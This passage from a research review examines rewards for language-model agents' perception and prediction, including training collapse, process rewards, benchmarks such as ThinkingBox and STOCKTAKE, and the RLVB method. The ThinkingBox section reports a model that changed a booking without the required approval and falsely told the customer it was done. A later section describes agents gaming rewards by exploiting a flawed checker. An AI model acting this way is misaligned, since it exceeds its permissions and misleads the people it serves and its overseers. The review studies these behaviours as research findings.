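Removing the division prevented the collapse, and so did discarding the groups in which every attempt failed, as expected if this explanation is right. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success on the same 140 games.

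| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9 |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7 |
| Same, discarding groups with no success | 40.7 |
| Same, normalising the prediction reward separately | 27.9 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9 |
| No division and no prediction reward | 57.9 |

The last two rows show that once training was safe, the agent did about as well without the prediction reward as with it. Each row is a single run with a margin of error of roughly eight points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

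Normalising the prediction reward separately limited its size but still magnified trivial differences between predictions. A second run scored 32.1%, while ordinary GRPO scored 40.7% from the same random starting point.

Whether training collapsed also depended on the algorithm. PPO, which uses a critic, did not collapse with the same reward. Neither did RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide, or REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole training batch. GiGPO, which also compares steps that start from the same state, kept the division within groups and collapsed. These were single runs, but together they suggest that dividing within groups caused the collapse.

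The remedy has to come early. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after an agent's success had reached zero, the agent had no successes in any of 11 further tests. Gradually reducing the reward to zero over the whole run also failed, but a faster reduction that finished before the decline began left the agent with a success rate of 40.1%. A simple alarm can give some warning. It goes off once the agent's outputs have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% correct, and its episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. In Wang's tests, it went off 13 to 73 steps before each of three collapses, with one possible false alarm in 11 healthy runs.

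Replacing the prediction rewards with random numbers that varied as much reduced success in tests during training from 49.5% to 23.4%, but the agent never collapsed. Magnified noise therefore causes part of the damage by slowing learning, while a total collapse seems to require a score that the agent can raise by its own behaviour.

Other rewards didn't cause a collapse, but they didn't help either. Rewarding only improvements in prediction accuracy gave a success rate of 32.1%. With a reward for correct recall, which is closer to a perception reward, recall accuracy rose from 65% to 95% during training. This evidently didn't help with the task, since the agent's success rate was 44.3% and three ordinary GRPO runs averaged 44.1%.

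### Training on predictions, and on nonsense

Wang also used the prediction as an auxiliary loss, with the correct description of the next observation as the target, and left the rewards unchanged. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates from up to three random seeds.

| Extra training target | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 40.7 | 48.6 |
| Correct next observation | 68.6 | 57.9 | 52.1 |
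| Correct descriptions, shuffled between steps | 81.4 | 67.9 | not tested |
| Random words in the same format | 87.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Random words without the format | 67.9 | not tested | not tested |
| None, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6 | not tested | not tested |

Training on the correct target raised the average from 44.1% to 59.5%, but shuffled descriptions and random words, which teach nothing about the next observation, did as well or better. The gain therefore isn't evidence that the agent learned how its world works. Extra passes over the data had little effect, and adding random noise to the updates had none, so neither extra computation nor a random disturbance explains the gain. Wang suggests that training on new text acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from narrowing its behaviour too much, but doesn't show how.

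This result makes it harder to interpret other gains from auxiliary losses. For instance, GLANCE trains a vision encoder to predict the next image, and a version with shuffled images would show how much of its gain depends on the content. This doubt applies less to Allchin's auxiliary loss, because he could use probes to check whether the network had learned the state.

The auxiliary loss also sometimes did harm. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training on the correct target gave 85.0% on one seed, but the runs on the other two seeds fell to zero. Shuffled targets gave 79.3%. Halving the weight of the correct target prevented the collapse on one of the two failed seeds. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the correct target gave 63.0% and 46.0% on two seeds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary GRPO.

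The prediction reward also failed in WebShop. In an easy version with 1,000 products, the agent never made much progress, and its success rate in tests during training was 1.0%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. In a harder version with 1.18 million products, the agent matched ordinary GRPO for about 60 steps, then its performance collapsed. WebShop gives partial credit, so the problem can occur even when a group doesn't fail completely. It's enough that the task rewards in a group vary less than the prediction rewards.

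### Does this apply to reports of the current state?

The dark-room agents were rewarded for predicting the next observation, not for describing the current state. An agent can improve its predictions by choosing actions with obvious results. If the repair agent keeps inspecting A, it always correctly predicts "sound" but never finds out whether C or D is faulty.

A reward for state reports can create incentives of this kind, and their strength depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the probability that the report gives to the faulty machine, inspecting C raises it from 0.5 to 1, so the agent has a reason to inspect it. If the score compares the report with the exact posterior, an accurate report gets full marks whether the agent inspects C or goes back to A. The agent then has no reason to avoid the useful inspection unless it often misreads new evidence, which would make going back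 to A safer.

The cancelling coefficient affects scores of state reports just as much, even when those scores are perfectly accurate. However, the magnified reward encourages different behaviour.

A third environment, HiddenRule-Gym, shows how predicting observations and knowing the state can come apart. It consists of rooms and devices governed by hidden rules, and it is simple enough for a program to calculate

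coverage = I(features; state) / H(state)

H(state) is the uncertainty about the state, and I(features; state) is how much of that uncertainty the predicted features would remove. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for predicting generic features, its prediction accuracy reached 99% within about 20 steps. But its score on a test of its beliefs about the environment fell from 0.51 to 0.24, and its success rate stayed close to that of an agent with no prediction reward.

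Predicting features that covered more of the uncertainty improved success only up to a point. Success peaked at 34.3% when the features covered 48% of the uncertainty, compared with 10.7% for the agent with no prediction reward. At 90% coverage, success fell back to 10.7%, probably because the model couldn't learn to predict so much. The agents with the prediction reward were trained without dividing by the standard deviation, while the comparison agent was trained with it, so the reward may not be the only cause of the peak. Still, the pattern supports choosing features that reveal the state and that the model can learn.

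VAGEN's agents also earned rewards for predicting what would come next, and they improved. Wang argues that the two results are compatible. In Wang's explanation, a reward is dangerous when its scores still vary within a group while they dominate the advantages, so a different way of assigning credit could avoid the problem. VAGEN does assign credit differently, but GiGPO's collapse shows that changing the method isn't enough by itself. According to Wang, VAGEN's description also leaves out a crucial detail, whether it divides by the standard deviation within a group. Wang therefore says that VAGEN's success is compatible with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

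Several features of VAGEN make that explanation plausible. It uses a critic, as PPO does, and PPO didn't fail in the dark-room experiments. VAGEN also scores reports of the current state, and its short episodes leave less room for repetition. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Agent-BRACE does rescale its belief rewards within groups, but the model that receives them doesn't choose the actions, so it can't stay in one place to make its reports easier.

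### Rewards for finding the right document

Step rewards can also fail without obvious signs. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. Besides rewarding correct answers and the correct format, they tried adding a reward of 0.1 when the agent answered wrongly but one of the documents it retrieved contained the correct answer. The table shows average scores on seven sets of questions, where 1 means every answer was right.

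| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The average fell in three of the four comparisons and hardly changed in the fourth. In a further test with the larger model and PPO, performance got worse as the retrieval reward grew. Jin and colleagues conclude that the retrieval reward is unnecessary, because the agent already learns to write good search queries from the reward for correct answers.

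The reward values may have contributed. The 7-billion-parameter model earned 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.4 for a wrong one. With the retrieval reward, finding the right document and then answering wrongly earned 0.5, so the benefit of reading the document correctly fell from 0.6 to 0.5. Applying the retrieval reward to correct answers too would have avoided this reduction.

The experiment also rewarded the agent for obtaining evidence, whether or not the agent understood it. An agent could retrieve a page with the answer, fail to notice the answer and still receive the 0.1 reward. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding successful searches in this way, but only indirect evidence about perception rewards.

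A reward for correct formatting, by contrast, raised the average of the 3-billion-parameter base model from 0.303 to 0.389 with PPO. An agent that writes its query in the wrong format gets no search results, so this reward addressed a problem that was blocking the task. Instruction-tuned models, which were already better at following formats, gained less, and several did worse.

### Process rewards that failed in deduction

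*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader failure. In one of its two datasets, the model has to work out the price of a dish from statements such as "6 tuna poke bowls cost 124 dollars more than 5 chicken shawarmas". It must find a chain of equations leading to that dish and ignore the irrelevant ones. Half of these problems are missing one necessary equation, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other dataset, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules.

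Ordinary GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which scored 50%. Liu and colleagues then tried many kinds of process reward. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit markers, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, by comparing intermediate values with the correct ones, or by how uncertain the model was. They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, and combining the two rewards. None of these designs worked for any model on either dataset.

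Checking a model's intermediate values against the true ones is close to a perception reward, since a program compares what the model writes with known facts. But the model calculates these values from information already in the question, and the difficult part is choosing which equation to use next. A model can work out several prices correctly and still choose a series of equations that doesn't lead to the answer.

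Liu and colleagues found it extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and the plausible ones worked differently for equations and for logical rules. The paper gives no scores for these attempts, so we can't tell whether any nearly worked.

The ANCHOR method worked much better. It adds a correct solution to each group of attempts, so the group always contains a success. This raised accuracy on the price questions to 65.7%, 60.6% and 99.3% for the three models. Starting with easier problems raised it to 94.1% and 97.1% for two of them but left the smallest at 50%. In Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph experiment, easier examples also succeeded where step-level rewards failed. When a model can't yet do the task, showing it a solution or an easier version may help more than grading its steps.

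### When the final reward is enough

A final reward can work well if it checks everything that matters and the agent already succeeds some of the time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a system developed at Microsoft for testing and training agents on business tasks such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. Afterwards, a set of programs checks the final state of the database, including whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. A few tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message. With m checks, each giving 0 or 1, the reward is

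R = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₘ

One failed check makes the whole reward zero. The agent receives nothing for individual steps or for describing the situation correctly.

In one task in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking and its payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

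Across all 507 benchmark tasks, training raised the model's success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. Kundu and Milletari report that the number of tasks the model completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. But their paper also gives the untrained model's figure as 10.93%, or about 55 tasks, so reliability may have improved somewhat less.

These conditions suit final rewards. The untrained model completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.93% every time, so its results were mixed on roughly 78% of tasks. If the training tasks were similar, most groups would have contained both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B started at 5.7% and reached only 13.3%, though its training also updated fewer weights.

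ThinkingBox also removes some sources of luck. Every attempt starts from the same database, and no attempt can affect another. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the system reports infrastructure failures separately and doesn't count them as failed tasks, so a broken server shouldn't lower an agent's reward.

But these results don't show that a perception reward would add nothing, because Li and colleagues didn't try one. Their analysis of failures suggests it might help. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failed attempts mainly involved problems with tools. Agents didn't recover from error messages, unmet conditions or unsuccessful searches, and some carried on as if an action had worked. An agent that thinks it issued a refund when the tool returned an error is wrong about the state.

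Checking the final database also can't distinguish knowledge from luck. An agent that skips an eligibility check may still leave the database correct and earn the full reward if the customer happens to be eligible, as in attempt 2 of the repair example. Training is likely to discourage this habit only if enough tasks have ineligible customers.

### Scoring progress instead of perception

When final rewards are too sparse, rewarding progress may be better than rewarding perception. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DM-PRM, which uses a separate "decision model" to estimate whether each step made progress towards completing the task. The model outputs a probability instead of text and needs no special training for this. Its input includes the log of the episode and whether the agent succeeded.

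The probability p becomes a credit for the step:

credit = (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all steps in a group of attempts. Training multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the advantage from the reinforcement-learning method.

This design avoids part of the dark-room problem. Suppose four steps have probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51. Ordinary normalisation would turn these into −1, −1, +1 and +1, but the lower limit of 0.1 on the divisor reduces them to −0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.05. The weight also has its intended effect because it is applied after the division.

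The table shows the percentage success rates of three methods before and after adding DM-PRM, for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Like GiGPO, GraphGPO evaluates individual steps using states that recur across attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
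| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

The gains are largest for GRPO, which otherwise does not distinguish between steps. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, so the outcomes gave GRPO no training signal on those tasks. The decision model could still identify useful steps in the failed attempts. In one, for example, it gave high scores for opening the fridge and taking a potato, and scores near zero for actions that had no effect. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run.

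Unlike the agents in the dark room, the trained agents went to new places more often than they returned to old ones, and their idle actions, such as looking around or checking the inventory, fell from 23% to 3% of steps.

Success depended heavily on what the score measured. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one, and 0 to the rest. After 60 rounds of training, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with ordinary GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. Under the rule, agents learned to look around and examine objects, which counted as having an effect but didn't advance the task.

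Each of these figures comes from one run, but the differences are large. The figures also limit how far the dark-room results generalise. Wang concludes that the way a signal enters training matters and its content doesn't, yet here two signals entered in the same way and had opposite effects. Wang's conclusion may hold for predictions of the next observation but not for every step-level reward.

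DM-PRM had a problem on WebShop that could also affect perception rewards. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases received low scores and searches high ones. When Fan and colleagues compared the scores of all steps with the same average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. State reports are probably also harder to get right at some moments, such as just after a tool returns an error. A single average for all reports would then discourage the actions that lead to those moments, even if the task requires them.

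The study doesn't compare DM-PRM with a perception reward, so it can't show which works better. Judging progress requires some understanding of the state, but in DM-PRM the decision model supplies that understanding. The agent never has to state what it believes, and it gets full credit for a useful step even if its reason was mistaken.

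## When does perception accuracy predict performance better than reward?

Perception accuracy should predict an agent's later success better than its training reward does when the agent fails mainly because it misreads the state and the reward does not reflect those errors. The evidence is indirect, since no study appears to have compared the two predictors. In small networks, better knowledge of the state is correlated with better performance. But some language-model agents that perceive the state about equally well perform very differently because they differ in how they act on that information.

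### What a direct test would look like

An experimenter could train many agents, or save many checkpoints of one agent, and record each one's share of correct state reports and average terminal reward at the end of training. They would then run every agent on new tasks and calculate how strongly each measure correlates with success on those tasks.

The agents should report on the same situations, since an agent that stays where nothing happens can easily describe what it sees. They should also have trained for equally long, because almost every measure improves during training. The perception score is a more reliable predictor if the agents were never rewarded for it. Wang's dark-room agents, which were rewarded for prediction, reached perfect scores but almost never succeeded.

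### How much can better perception add?

Let q be the share of episodes in which an agent perceives the state correctly, a its success rate in those episodes, and b its success rate in the rest. Then

success = q · a + (1 − q) · b

Raising perception accuracy, q, increases the success rate by the change in q multiplied by a − b, where a is the success rate when the agent perceives the state correctly and b is the success rate when it doesn't. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts success from 0.62 to 0.76. If a exceeds b by only 0.1, the same improvement in q adds 0.02.

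This forecast holds only if a and b stay the same while q changes, and training often changes all three. Comparing an agent's episodes can give a misleading value for a − b, because tasks that are easy to read may also be easy to finish. Correcting the agent's misreadings would then help less than the comparison suggests. Wu and colleagues' substitution test avoids this problem by replacing a model's reading with a correct one.

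If a and b were the same for all agents, perception accuracy would predict success perfectly. Differences in a and b weaken the prediction. If q, a and b vary independently from agent to agent, with standard deviations σ_q, σ_a and σ_b, the correlation between q and success is roughly

r = (a − b) · σ_q / √[(a − b)² · σ_q² + q² · σ_a² + (1 − q)² · σ_b²]

where q, a and b now stand for averages over the agents. The table assumes an average q of 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.05 for a and b.

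| Average a − b | Standard deviation of q | Correlation of q with success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Perception accuracy predicts performance well when misreadings do a lot of harm and the agents differ widely in how often they misread. If they all perceive about equally well, accuracy is a poor predictor of which one will succeed, even when every misreading is disastrous.

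### When is the reward a poor guide?

The training reward has an advantage as a predictor because it usually measures success itself. Suppose each episode for the agents in the first row of the table contains ten independent state reports. With 20 episodes per agent, the correlation with true success would be about 0.61 for average reward and 0.84 for measured perception accuracy. With 200 episodes, it would be about 0.93 for reward and 0.87 for perception. Perception does better in the small sample because it provides ten measurements per episode. But most training runs contain thousands of episodes, so noise alone will rarely make perception the better predictor by the end.

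More episodes don't help if perception mistakes rarely cause failure on the training tasks but often do on the test tasks. Suppose that in training, agents succeed 100% of the time when they perceive the state correctly and 95% when they don't, while on new tasks those rates are 90% and 20%. An agent with 80% perception accuracy and another with 95% would both succeed at least 99% of the time in training. On the new tasks, they would succeed 76% and 87% of the time. Training reward is near its maximum for both agents, so it barely distinguishes them, while perception accuracy still does.

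Perception accuracy may also be the better predictor when agents game the reward. If agents discover that a checker accepts some wrong results, their reward rises even though they haven't improved at the task. An independent check of their state reports may show which agents still perceive the task's state correctly, but only if the flaw that inflates the reward doesn't also inflate the perception score.

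### Knowledge of the state in small networks

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) come closest to testing this directly in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained small networks with five kinds of memory cell on tasks simple enough for a program to compute or approximate the exact posterior. In one task, the agent sees at the start whether treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor, and has to remember this until it gets there. In another, it climbs a mountain knowing only its approximate altitude.

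Periodically during training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's internal activity and the exact posterior. This measures how much information, in bits, the activity contains about what the agent should believe. They compared this estimate with the agent's return, its total discounted reward in test episodes.

| Task | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
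|---|---|---|
| Corridor of length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Corridor of length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Corridor of length 50, with some random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, starting direction unknown | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations pool checkpoints from all of training, so they partly reflect knowledge and performance both improving with practice. But in the shorter corridor without random moves, the kinds of network that performed better at a given point in training also held more information about the state. No network with less than about 5 bits of this information reached the highest return in either of the corridors without random moves.

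The study didn't compare this measure with the training reward. Training directly optimized the return, and the test episodes came from the same task, so a well-measured training reward would probably have predicted performance better.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task. During training, the network's information about the relevant variables rose, while its information about the irrelevant ones fell. But with four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the network still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more information to hold. A score that counted all information equally would have measured mostly useless information. Information about the relevant variables also kept rising long after the agent had reached the best policy, when it could no longer improve performance.

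### Accurate models that control badly

Robotics researchers had already found that greater accuracy doesn't always improve performance. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and uses it to plan. The model is trained to predict accurately, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that arises when they don't, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

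Researchers compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert performance. This trend did not hold on data covering more of the possible states. In the pole task, reward was also highest at a very different point in training from when prediction error was lowest.

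They then took one pole-balancing model and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98 because one small error at a critical moment was enough to spoil the plan, even though average accuracy on the test data improved slightly.

Average accuracy weights all errors equally, but a planner doesn't encounter them equally often. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, for instance because the model overestimates the reward there. An agent may also do well with an inaccurate model if its actions never lead to the states where the model is wrong.

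Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to accuracy near the best path. This helped the pole-balancing agent learn from less data, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained the model and the policy on the same objective. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys many such remedies. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has only one task, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

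These models predict what will happen next rather than report what is true now, but a perception score can likewise be high when an agent gets many facts right and one critical fact wrong.

### The knowing-doing gap

Unlike a planning program, which always acts on its model, a language model may state the right belief and then act as if it believed something else. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. In an earlier study of repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, models gave a correct rationale for 87% of their decisions, yet still took the option that had looked best so far over the one they had just worked out to be optimal. Deb and Krishnan cite this finding in *STOCKTAKE* (2026) and point out that such studies involve decisions with a known right answer. They wanted to measure the gap over a long task, where knowing something helps only if the agent responds at the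 right time and at a reasonable cost.

Their benchmark, published in July 2026, puts a language model in charge of an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six conditions are hidden: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and whether a canal is open. The agent sees noisy symptoms of these conditions, such as waiting times at the port. Each week it places an order and has to write down its reasons. Shipping by sea costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20.

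The agent's actions never affect the hidden conditions, so every agent can face exactly the same sequence of problems. This also makes it possible to compute a reference policy. A program updates the exact posterior for each hidden condition, samples about 200 possible futures, and takes whichever of a short list of actions is cheapest on average. It sees only the symptoms, as the agent does, though it also knows the true probabilities behind them, which the agent has only in rough description. At the other extreme is a simple rule that ignores the symptoms and always orders up to a fixed stock level. The skill score places the agent between them:

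skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26.

A second language model read the weekly reasons and noted which conditions the agent had named as problems. The table shows the results for four models over 50 episodes each.

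| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay in weeks | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 |

The models detected almost the same share of problems, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignores all symptoms. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly at acting, not at estimating the state.

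The agents acted poorly in different ways. In the episode above, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port, then stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as usable stock. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another episode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised that the canal had closed and responded with air freight, a four-week price lock and 80 extra units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. The closure soon ended, but the costs continued. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the episodes with a freight price spike, it never locked in a price.

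Correlations between detection and skill mean little with only four models. Skill correlates with the share of problems detected (about 0.79), but it correlates even more strongly with a longer delay in noticing them (0.96). Together, these correlations would imply that a manager should notice more problems but notice them later, which is implausible.

The detection figures also leave out false alarms. A model that reported trouble in all six conditions every week would detect everything without delay, so the faster detection by Grok and DeepSeek may partly reflect more frequent warnings. Naming a problem also doesn't show that the model has judged its severity or likely duration, which strongly affect how much it should order. Some decisions that look like poor responses to a correctly perceived problem could therefore still result from misperceiving it.

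Deb and Krishnan also counted how often shelves ran empty in weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem. During long disruptions, shelves ran empty in 34–43% of those weeks. But the most skilful models didn't have the lowest rates, since an agent can also avoid empty shelves by overspending.

These counts show why a − b is hard to estimate from ordinary episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the troubled weeks it diagnosed and in 19% of those it missed. If success means having enough stock, a is 0.66 and b is 0.81, which would suggest that diagnosing a problem makes success less likely. This is probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout.

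### Teaching an agent to act on its belief

Sin and colleagues trained agents to narrow the knowing-doing gap in work published in November 2026. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses the exact posterior to score what the agent does. The rule described earlier for scoring a list of possible answers is an optional extra. The main version gives each turn the reward

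r = log π*(action | exact posterior)

where π* is the probability that a teacher policy would choose that action. The teacher compares the value of answering now with the expected value of first gathering more evidence. It also takes into account how often the agent answers correctly, so it asks an unreliable agent for more evidence.

In the cups game with two cups left, looking under either one scores about 0. Naming one as the answer scores −7.42, which means the teacher would do so only about 0.06% of the time. The guess receives this score even if it is right. An unnecessary extra look carries only a small penalty.

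Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible. The main reward does not depend on this line, but training still changes it because each update applies to the whole turn. The algorithm samples several turns from the same point in an episode and compares their rewards, so the agent gets no credit or blame for what happened earlier.

Sin and colleagues trained three image-reading models on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes Minesweeper and the cups game. They also tested the models on two sets of tasks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window, and in RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

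| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, but the agent writes the belief line | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, final reward | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| PPO, final reward | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO, final reward and judged beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 points on average. Some of this gain comes from writing the belief line, which added 3.8 points without any training. The gain is still large compared with the differences of up to four points between repeated training runs.

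In the PPO rows, the version with a perception reward, for which a language model compared the agent's stated beliefs with the true hidden state, beat PPO with only a final reward by 13.0 points on average. Part of that difference may come from having the agent write its beliefs, and part from avoiding whatever made plain PPO worse than no training.

### Better answers without more exact beliefs

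To explain RLVB's gains, Sin and colleagues grouped the answers by how much evidence the agent had when it gave them. They then divided the gain in accuracy into two parts:

gain = Σₑ (change in share of answers at level e) · (average accuracy at e) + Σₑ (change in accuracy at e) · (average share at e)

The first sum measures the benefit of answering with more evidence, and the second measures the benefit of using the same evidence better. They were +26.7 and −8.5 points on the five HiddenGames tasks that ask for an answer, +15.8 and −2.8 on Pro-Worlds, and +31.8 and +0.3 on RoboQuest. All or nearly all of the improvement came from waiting for more evidence.

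The trained agents kept going because they acted on their own belief lines. They did not choose more informative steps. When the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still named several answers, the untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns.

Yet the belief lines did not consistently become more exact. The table shows the percentage of belief lines that named exactly the answers still possible, before and after RLVB. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so language models judged its belief lines by a looser standard.

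| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 47.8 → 60.3 | 46.8 → 41.0 | 48.4 → 45.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | 82.4 → 75.0 | 77.1 → 69.3 | 75.7 → 70.8 |
| RoboQuest | 83.8 → 84.2 | 72.0 → 77.9 | 73.7 → 85.9 |

Training on HiddenGames raised the agents' accuracy on Pro-Worlds by about half, although anyone judging by these figures would have thought it had made them worse. Even the large improvement for Qwen3.5-4B on HiddenGames is partly due to better formatting. Before training, 29.5% of its lines were unreadable and counted as wrong, compared with 1.3% afterwards.

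The published figures also allow a rough version of the direct test. They cover four versions of each model that write a belief line, one untrained and three trained with variants of RLVB. Across these versions, the correlations between exactness and accuracy on Pro-Worlds were −0.74, −0.76 and −0.99 for the three models. On HiddenGames, they were −0.03, 0.12 and 0.67. The share of answers given too early predicted accuracy more consistently, with a negative correlation in all six cases, from −0.45 to −0.99. Four versions are far too few for precise estimates, but the results give no sign that exact beliefs predict success across these agents.

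Part of the explanation is that trained agents face harder questions. They often reach later stages of the task, whereas untrained agents usually guess before then. Sin and colleagues therefore compared belief lines in situations that all the agents had reached while several answers were still possible. In every comparison, the trained agents' lines were exact more often. For Qwen3-VL-8B on Pro-Worlds, exactness rose from 66.4% to 77.9% in these situations, although it fell over all turns.

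### What happened when the beliefs earned a reward

Sin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with and without the extra reward for an exact belief line, using the same reduced amount of data for both. The next table shows the results for both versions as percentages.

| Measure | Reward for actions only | Reward for actions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact belief lines, HiddenGames | 39 | 57 |
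| Exact belief lines, Pro-Worlds | 60 | 82 |
| Accuracy, HiddenGames | 35.3 | 35.9 |
| Accuracy, Pro-Worlds | 23.9 | 21.7 |
| Accuracy, RoboQuest | 55.5 | 45.8 |

The belief reward raised belief accuracy by 18 and 22 points but did not improve the answers. It also changed how the agent acted, and therefore a and b, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that correct beliefs were nearly useless in these tasks. On HiddenGames, when the agent's line named a single answer, the agent gave an answer on 98% of turns where the evidence supported naming only one and on 95% of turns where it didn't. Without the belief reward, the figures were 83% and 44%. An agent that sometimes holds off on answering can check again and correct a mistaken line.

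Rewarding only the belief line worked worst. Accuracy on HiddenGames was 24.6%, the same as without training, and on RoboQuest it fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. With this reward, the agent did not learn when to stop looking.

Mistakes in perception should matter more when an agent acts well on its beliefs. RLVB reduced the share of answers given too early from 76–87% to 44–46%, so misread evidence accounts for more of the remaining failures. The share of episodes that ended in a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. In the cups game and two similar tasks, the agent's own line had ruled out the true answer in at least 85% of such cases. When it had enough evidence in these tasks, Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 86.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% and 52.3% for the other two models. Perception accuracy might predict success quite well among agents like these. Sin and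 colleagues expect that reading the evidence more accurately will now lead to better answers, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Giving the agent the right belief

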